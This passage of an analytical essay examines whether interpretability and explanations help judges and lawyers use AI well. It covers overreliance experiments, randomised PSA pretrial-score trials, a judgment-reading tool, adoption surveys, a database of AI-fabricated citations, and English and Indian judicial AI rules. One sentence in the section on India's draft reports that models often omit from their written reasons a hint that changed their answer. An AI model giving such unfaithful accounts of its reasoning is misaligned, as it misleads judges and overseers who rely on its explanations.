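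Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, with people studying the formula so closely that they failed to notice the odd apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a note that the apartment was unusual. Among them, the difference between those who could see the formula and those who could not essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. This evidence is weaker because it compares separate experiments.

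A judge with a points table could make the same mistake. If a defendant missed court because he was in hospital, a judge who carefully adds up the points will confirm that the score follows the rules, but may not ask whether the rules suit this defendant. A note on the report that staff had recorded an unusual reason for the absence might help more than the table does.

This doesn't undermine the case for publishing the table, because the task in the apartment experiments is more like a judge glancing at a score between hearings than a defence lawyer looking for errors in one client's score.

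### Explanations for right and wrong advice

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is so much more accurate, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

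Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave written arguments for an answer to the law school questions. Some participants saw only the AI's advice and its confidence level, with no explanation.

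People who had AI help did better on all three tasks than either the AI or people working alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over the confidence figure. The explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the invented table.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how explanations can lead people to rely too much on AI. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, and the software highlights only the praise, a reader may stop there. Highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced overreliance, but people did slightly worse overall than when they saw only the evidence for the AI's answer. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues tried explaining both answers only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve results either.

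The law school questions are the closest of these tasks to legal work, and a written argument is closer to what lawyers want than a chart of feature weights, so it is discouraging that the arguments helped no more than a number. But the participants were online workers. Lawyers might be better at finding the flaw in a bad argument, or more easily persuaded by one that sounds professional.

A court could use the simpler alternative by printing, next to the young man's PSA score of 4, the New Mexico finding that about 72% of people with that score had no new arrest or charge. This would show the judge that a prediction of rearrest would usually be wrong, though it wouldn't explain the score.

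### When checking costs less than redoing the work

An explanation can encourage overreliance because people take it as a sign of competence. A colleague who gives detailed reasons has usually thought about the problem, so those reasons deserve some weight. But software can produce detailed reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so they are much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

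People can avoid this mistake by checking the reasons, but checking takes time. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. The researchers found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the answer easy enough to verify, or when people have a strong enough incentive to get it right.

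Suppose a language model tells a lawyer that a lease required notice by 1 March. Finding the deadline herself would mean spending an hour reading 60 pages. If the model cites clause 14, she can check the answer in a minute, and she probably will. If it instead writes three paragraphs about how it interpreted the lease, she still has to read the lease to know whether they are true. She may skip the check and accept the answer because the paragraphs sound careful.

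A lawyer can quickly check an AI's citation and still miss something. Clause 14 may match what the model reported while clause 31 changes the deadline. The citation helps her catch a false statement about clause 14, but to catch the omission she has to read the other clauses.

Knowing when to rely on a risk score is even harder. If an explanation shows that half of the young man's points came from a pending charge, a judge can quickly check whether the charge is really pending, but she can't learn from the explanation whether he will be arrested again. An explanation can help her catch a wrong fact or notice that the score left out something important. It helps little with the most common kind of error, in which every fact is correct but the person behaves differently from most people with that score.

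### A pretrial score in Dane County

The best evidence about real judges comes from randomised trials of the PSA. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person must pay cash bail to be released or can sign a promise to return (a signature bond). From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the commissioner received the PSA in a random half of cases. Local rules turned its scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner could ignore.

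*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family. Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an attack on his fiancée. The commissioner called it "a close call", followed the PSA and released the man on a signature bond. Both lawyers had argued about bail in front of him, so the score probably mattered more as a tiebreaker than for the facts it contained.

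*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the original analysis of these data covered a single judge. The table shows how often the decision was cash bail for each PSA recommendation.

| PSA's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see the PSA | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
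|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made the judge more likely to decide as it recommended, whether it advised for or against cash bail, but the judge still rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

It is harder to tell whether this made the decisions better. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have offended or missed court if released on a signature bond, and a signature bond from someone who would not have. But when the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond.

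Random assignment solves part of the problem, because both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would offend on a signature bond. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. Without the PSA, the judge gives 700 people signature bonds, and 140 are arrested again while 560 are not. With the PSA, the judge gives 680 people signature bonds, and 130 are arrested again while 550 are not. The PSA has prevented ten wrong releases, but ten fewer harmless people got signature bonds, so ten more must have got cash bail. The total number of errors is the same, and researchers can work this out without knowing which people were harmless.

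Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the real data and found that the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate. They also found no clear sign that the judge overruled the PSA in the right cases, either when it recommended cash bail or when it recommended a signature bond. Always following the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, so an explanation that merely persuaded the judge to follow the score more often could have made the decisions worse.

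### Why better advice might have changed little

The trial's final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the PSA caused modest changes in bail decisions. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But arrests for a new offence before the case ended were about as common in the PSA half (28%) as in the other half (27%). Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

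Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA may not have separated risky people from safe ones well in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. The bail decision may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that it would have changed how only about 5% of the people arrested behaved. If that is right, even a judge who knew exactly when to trust the PSA could have prevented very few offences.

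The trial is therefore weak evidence about interpretability. The PSA is about as readable as a risk score can be, so the result shows that giving a judge a readable score doesn't guarantee better decisions. But no judge in the trial got an opaque score, or the same score without its inputs, so the trial can't show whether readability helped. A court could test this by giving some judges the PSA's full report and others only the recommendation.

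### Judges who were stricter than the score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger sample, 9,855 first arrests, from a related trial in four Utah counties. Judges made the initial bail decision from a file, without a hearing, and half of the files included the PSA. The PSA report listed the scores, the nine inputs, the events in the person's criminal record that produced them, and a recommendation.

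In Dane County, the PSA was usually stricter than the judge when the two disagreed, but in Utah the judges were usually stricter. When the Utah judges couldn't see the PSA, they imposed cash bail in about 80% of the cases in which it would have recommended release without bail. When they could see it, and could read everything that went into the recommendation, they still imposed cash bail in about 72% of such cases.

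Whether they were right to reject it depends on more than the chance of another arrest. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups:

- people who would not be arrested again whatever the judge decided
- people whom cash bail would keep from being arrested again
- people who would be arrested again only if the judge imposed cash bail, perhaps because a spell in jail cost them their job
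- people who would be arrested again either way

An ordinary risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail. It can't separate the second group from the fourth because both are high-risk, even though cash bail prevents an offence only in the second. A judge could understand every point in the young man's score and still not know whether bail would prevent an offence.

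Imai and colleagues therefore don't give a single verdict on whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah. The more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA, since it made them more lenient. Someone who cares mostly about preventing new offences may find the result unclear or prefer the judges' unaided decisions. The invented table at the start of this section avoids this difficulty by assuming every piece of advice is either right or wrong.

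### Faster reading with links to the source

Explanations can also help people understand a legal document, and readers can check them against the text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *JudgmentLens*) built a tool that uses AI to turn a Chinese court judgment into a summary, a timeline, a table of evidence and a diagram of the court's reasoning. Most items link to the passage they came from, so a reader can check one by clicking the link and reading a short passage. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, explanations this easy to check should reduce overreliance.

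Sixteen people with no legal training each read two theft judgments of about 14 pages, one as an ordinary PDF and one with the tool, and answered five questions about each.

| | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| How well readers felt they understood (out of 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

With the tool, people finished sooner and felt they understood more, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in test scores was not, though with so few participants the study could have missed a real improvement in comprehension. Feeling more certain without understanding more could be risky for lawyers, because a lawyer who feels sure of a judgment has less reason to reread it.

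The experiment could not measure overreliance because the researchers had checked the AI's summaries against the judgments beforehand and had not planted any mistakes for participants to catch. In a later comparison of JudgmentLens, a chatbot and a plain PDF of the original judgment, participants rated the PDF the easiest to verify, although 13 of the 16 ranked JudgmentLens first for checking sources efficiently. One participant complained that a link could open several passages at once, which meant reading all of them.

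A test with lawyers would need some summaries with errors, including omissions. The links should help a reader notice a wrong date or rejected evidence listed as accepted. They would help much less if the tool left out a paragraph that changed the outcome, because no link would lead to it.

### Can explanations make legal AI safe to rely on?

Gultekin-Várkonyi considers explanations a possible remedy for invented material and overreliance in legal work. She argues that language models sound confident and human, which leads lawyers and judges to give them more authority than they deserve. In one of her examples, a Turkish enforcement office preferred ChatGPT's calculation of a rent to undisputed documents. She thinks systems should be explainable by design. Like supporters of argument-based explanation, she wants them to give reasons that the other side can contest, rather than feature weights.

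The experiments support only part of this. An explanation that opponents can contest is useful in court, where someone has the time and a motive to attack it. A judge or lawyer working alone with the tool may have neither. Bansal and colleagues also found that written arguments did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. The type of explanation seems to matter less than whether the reader can quickly check it against something other than the model. In the Turkish case, a calculation showing the starting rent, the rate of increase and the clause that set that rate might have exposed the mistake if an official had compared it with the documents.

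Gultekin-Várkonyi is not very confident in the remedy herself. She warns that checking an AI system's work can take more effort than doing the work by hand. She recommends that lawyers and courts avoid these tools until the problems of fabrication and overreliance are completely solved, which she believes is impossible. That standard is too strict for tasks where errors are easy to find. A lawyer who uses a language model to find a clause and then reads the clause relies on the model very little. The recommendation is more persuasive for a judge who asks for a summary of a long file, because the judge can be sure the summary left out nothing important only by reading the file.

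## Has interpretability decided which AI tools the legal world adopts?

Courts and lawyers have adopted both interpretable and opaque tools. The Public Safety Assessment, whose factors and weights are public, has spread widely, but so has COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Lawyers have also taken up language models that nobody can fully interpret. The spread of these opaque tools contradicts the expectation, common among supporters of interpretable AI, that courts and lawyers will avoid tools they cannot understand.

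### Why risk scores spread

More than 50 US jurisdictions have implemented the PSA, according to Good Morning America. An online survey of pretrial risk assessment instruments (PRAI), *Where are PRAI being used*, found 11 entire states and 178 counties in other states using one of the common national tools, which include the PSA, COMPAS, and tools from Virginia and Ohio. A companion page, *National Tools*, lists another 49 counties with their own tools. These counts are undated and have probably changed.

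The PSA may be popular for reasons other than its readability. It is free, and Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that developed it, also supports the organisation that helps courts implement it. A county with little money had a good reason to choose the PSA even if nobody there looked at the points table. COMPAS is a commercial product, so price and readability both favour the PSA, and their effects are hard to separate.

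Officials also had other reasons for wanting a risk score. When the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures) announced early pilot sites in Arizona, California and North Carolina, it quoted Arizona's chief justice, Rebecca Berch, as saying that people who were no threat and would appear for trial should not stay in jail because they couldn't afford bail. This argument supports replacing cash bail with a risk assessment, whether or not the assessment's method is public.

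Staffing mattered too. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025), in *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, interviewed legal and community figures in seven US counties. Counties that already had a pretrial services programme were generally more likely to adopt the PSA, and their staff and data systems helped them avoid problems in using it. The study focused on staff and data, so it is weak evidence on whether readability also mattered.

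Many counties had no choice about which tool to adopt, because some states require a specific one by statute or court order. A single state decision can therefore account for adoption in dozens of counties.

Readability may have indirectly helped adoption by making a tool easier to defend in public. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* page has validation studies of four pretrial tools that counties used in a pilot programme, including the PSA but not COMPAS. This fits the idea that public scrutiny favours published tools, but cost could also explain it.

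COMPAS is a better test of the claim that people won't adopt what they can't understand. It has assessed more than a million people, and *Loomis* allowed Wisconsin judges to keep using it. Its secrecy led to lawsuits and bad publicity but didn't stop courts from buying it.

### Where the law demands reasons

Laws that require explanations have a clearer effect. Górski reports that financial institutions rank explainable AI high among their priorities in surveys, and that legal obligations are one of the main reasons they write internal rules about it. Banks also often choose simple scoring methods because their staff find them easier to work with. A bank that can't tell an applicant why she was refused may be breaking the law, so a readable model has practical value.

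In legal practice, by contrast, Górski cites a 2023 global survey from the Liquid Legal Institute, a legal industry network, in which effectiveness outweighed the need for an explanation. He concludes that without legal pressure, it is enough for a tool to work. Most lawyers had little experience of language models when the survey came out, but their behaviour since then is consistent with its finding.

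The contrast between banks and law firms suggests that interpretability affects adoption mainly where the law requires it. A lawyer choosing a research tool doesn't have to explain to anyone how the model works, and the justice heading of the EU's AI Act doesn't cover tools for parties and their lawyers. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which will cover many tools for judges, don't start until December 2027, so it is too early to see their effect on what courts buy. A legal duty to explain also doesn't necessarily favour interpretable models, because if regulators accept explanations added to a black-box model, vendors can keep selling those models with SHAP charts.

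### Lawyers and language models

*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) collects surveys of legal professionals from 2023 to 2025. Many of the surveys came from companies that sell software to lawyers, including Clio and Thomson Reuters.

| What legal professionals reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI tools (survey of 1,028 people) | 79% |
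| Actively use generative AI (international survey of more than 1,200) | 26% |
| Consider it inappropriate for AI to give legal advice | 83% |
| Think AI representing clients in court "goes too far" | 96% |
| Name security as a major barrier | 54% |

The gap between 79% and 26% shows how much reported use depends on the sample and the question. A lawyer who tried a chatbot once might say she uses AI tools but not that she actively uses generative AI. Zhang and Xu also report that 80% of Florida lawyers were not using these tools. Vendors have an interest in high figures, because a lawyer who thinks her competitors have all adopted AI is more likely to buy it. The increase in use is less doubtful than its exact level. Zhang and Xu report that use among American lawyers rose from 19% in 2023 to 79%.

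The main barrier they report is security, which concerns what happens to a client's information and has little to do with how the model reasons. A law firm could understand a model perfectly and still be unable to use it if using it meant sending privileged documents to a company that might keep them.

These surveys don't support a full ranking of explainability against accuracy, confidentiality and cost. Together with the Liquid Legal Institute's result, they suggest that lawyers care first about whether a tool works and keeps information confidential. Explainability may still matter to them, because some may think a tool already explains its answers when it gives its sources.

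*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a test that the lawyer Adam Unikowsky ran in July 2025. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and key precedents from a US Supreme Court case he had recently argued, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate there, although Claude sometimes missed what a question was getting at. He could assess the answers because he knew the case, and he didn't need to know how the network produced them. A lawyer running the same test in an unfamiliar field would have been much easier to impress.

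### What federal judges use

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the best survey of judges, which was not run by a vendor. The survey went by email in late 2025 to a random sample of 502 out of 1,738 US federal judges, from bankruptcy and magistrate judges to appeals court judges, and 112 replied.

More than 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4%, about 25 people, used one daily or weekly. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that legal research was the most common use. A third permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

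The sample was random, but nearly four in five judges didn't answer, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. If only 30% of those who didn't answer had used AI, about 37% of the whole sample would have used it.

Jaitley and colleagues also found that judges who used AI in their private lives were more likely to use it at work. Outside work, 38% used it daily or weekly. Using a chatbot to plan a holiday teaches people roughly what it can do and how it goes wrong, even though its network remains just as hard to interpret. Familiarity may therefore build some of the trust that people expect interpretability to build. The correlation could also just mean that some judges like new technology. Overall, respondents were evenly split between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary.

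### Opening the source

Another possibility is that lawyers and judges want output they can check and care little about how the model produced it. A lawyer who can open the statute behind an answer has little use for an account of the model's internal activity. If she had only that account, she would still have to look up the law.

The federal survey offers some support for this. Judges were more likely to use legal technology platforms, such as Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, than general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. Legal platforms usually link their answers to a database of real cases. But they also tend to protect confidential material better, and courts may already pay for them, so the preference could have several causes.

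Zhang and Xu argue that people accept AI most readily for tasks with clear rules and verifiable results, such as legal research and contract review, and least readily for tasks that require value judgements. Their figures fit this pattern, but some measure what lawyers do and others measure what lawyers approve of. Lawyers who say a machine shouldn't appear in court also have an interest in protecting their own work. A cleaner test would offer lawyers two equally accurate tools at the same price, one that links to its sources and one that describes its reasoning, and see which they chose.

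Legal AI tools that link to their sources can still be unreliable. Many legal platforms use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to a language model to write the answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer models may do better. These tools can cite a real case but misstate what the court decided, and the link helps only if the lawyer opens it and reads the decision.

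Checking sources can't replace interpretability for a risk score, because no source shows whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can check only the facts and the formula behind the score, so a published scoring table matters much more for the PSA than it would for an AI research assistant.

### More than two thousand decisions about invented material

Courts can sanction people who don't check AI output. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher and lecturer, keeps a database of court decisions in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, usually fake citations. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 New York decision about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT. By late December 2025 the database held 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23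 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

About two-thirds of the cases are American. Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, counted 1,492 US cases out of 2,184 on 12 October. Charlotin says his coverage of the US is especially strong because court information is easier to get there, so other countries may have more cases than recorded. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a barrister's separate tracker has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain.

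The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. Subtracting these 1,390 cases from his total leaves 944 from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. More than 200 older decisions therefore seem to have reached him late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

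Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem, since there are relatively few cases. He is probably right that they affect a tiny share of court filings. But the database doesn't measure how often checking fails, because it includes only the failures that a court noticed and wrote about. Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, since anyone who searches for one will find nothing. If better models cite only real cases but sometimes misdescribe them, the count could fall while the remaining errors get harder to spot.

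Lawyers and people representing themselves have both filed material invented by AI, and Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that they were most often using chatbots. That may be because chatbots invent more than legal platforms do, or because more people use chatbots. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes an Indian case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which a trial court made the same mistake by relying on precedents that AI had fabricated.

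Lawyers who rely on false citations can face serious penalties. In September 2026 a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after the lawyer relied on false citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The judge also ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 in costs.

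Courts have also tightened their filing rules. One American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited", which covers misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. According to Chambers' *Digital explainer when is AI use acceptable for legal matters*, a British immigration tribunal changed its claim form after a sharp rise in fictitious authorities, and lawyers must now give a confirmation backed by a statement of truth. Neither rule requires lawyers to understand how the model works, and under the American rule even those who do must still check the cases they cite.

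Charlotin has built a reference checker, PelAIkan, that detects hallucinations automatically. Such a tool checks only the finished document, so it works equally well whichever model wrote the text. Checking whether a cited case is real, at least, can be done without interpretability.

### England and Wales make the judge responsible

Courts have had to decide what to require of their own AI tools. On 9 October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in which it promises a "cautious but positive" approach. The statement came from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who had earlier used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law.

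The statement bars AI from deciding cases or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. A judge must also review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable". *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to the standard large organisations expect, and have web access switched off.

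All three of those features concern the security and handling of information. None requires anyone to be able to follow the model, so a language model with billions of unreadable weights could qualify. The judiciary relies instead on human responsibility and testing. Its pilots have covered work such as transcription, redaction, chronologies and summaries, and have measured how reliable the tools are and how much human checking they need. A steering group must assess new tools and new uses before they go ahead.

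Making a judge accountable for verifying everything gives her a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the checking easier. To check a chronology for omissions, she has to read the documents it came from, so the tool saves her little reading. If she skips them, she is accountable for something she hasn't checked.

Ho and Martin want American judges to have a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing leading models. That would suit a system based on responsibility, because a judge who has seen a model fail on familiar cases has a better idea of what to verify.

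### India's draft asks for explanations too

India's proposed rules, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), go further. They appeared on 3 June as a draft for public comment. The consultation was extended to 15 July, according to the High Court of Uttarakhand's notice *Extension of time for submission of views/comments by stakeholders* (2026), and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November.

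Like the English statement, the draft makes people responsible. The officer who uses AI is solely accountable for the decision and can't blame a hallucination or the AI's opacity. But the draft lets an officer skip verification by giving written reasons, whereas the English rule requires a judge to verify every output.

The draft also makes explainability a condition of use, which the English approach does not. It would ban any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system from a court process that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty, and no authority could relax the ban. A system counts as explainable if it can, on request, produce an account of the reasoning, factors, weightings and process behind an output that a judge or litigant can understand without technical training.

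It is unclear how language models fit into this. The draft presumes in favour of adopting AI, and permits research tools and document summaries with prior approval. But it defines a black box as a system, typically based on deep learning, whose logic nobody can explain by identifiable rules or factors, and that describes a language model very well. A summary of a bail file could affect someone's liberty, so on a strict reading the ban would rule out some of the uses the draft allows earlier.

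On a lenient reading of the definition, almost any language model would pass, because it can write a comprehensible account of its reasoning on request. The definition refers to the process by which the system "arrived at" its output, which suggests that the account should be faithful, but it sets no test of faithfulness. When a hint changes a model's answer, the model often leaves the hint out of its written reasons. An official could therefore approve a tool for its clear explanations even if they don't describe how it reached its outputs. The final regulations would be much stronger if they required developers to show that changing a factor named in the explanation changes the output.

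The draft restricts risk scores more than language models. Courts could not use AI to score anyone's flight risk, likelihood of reoffending or eligibility for bail, even with a readable formula. A table as simple as the PSA might fall outside the ban, since the draft defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions, and a fixed table does not learn. If it did count as AI, India would exclude one of the most interpretable tools courts have while still allowing some of the least interpretable. Such a ban must rest on an objection to judging people by predictions at all, which making the tool interpretable would not address.

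### When AI drafts the decision

Some courts already use language models in work close to the decision. Zhang and Xu describe the Shenzhen Intermediate Court in China as the first to bring them into judicial decision-making on a large scale. Its system covers 85 steps of the court process and almost all civil and commercial cases. Zhang and Xu report notable gains in efficiency and deep concerns among the court's management. People cannot follow any language model from input to output, so neither this court nor the one behind the Rotterdam drafting pilot can have required that.

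In principle, both the English statement and the Indian draft would allow a judge to use AI for drafting if the judge made the decision. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the American survey, works roughly this way. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes decides the case first and then has AI draft the ruling. With more than 20 years on the bench, he has a good chance of noticing when a draft departs from his reasons or gets the law wrong. A newly appointed judge using the same tool on an unfamiliar subject would be much less able to tell whether the ruling was right, though just as accountable for it.
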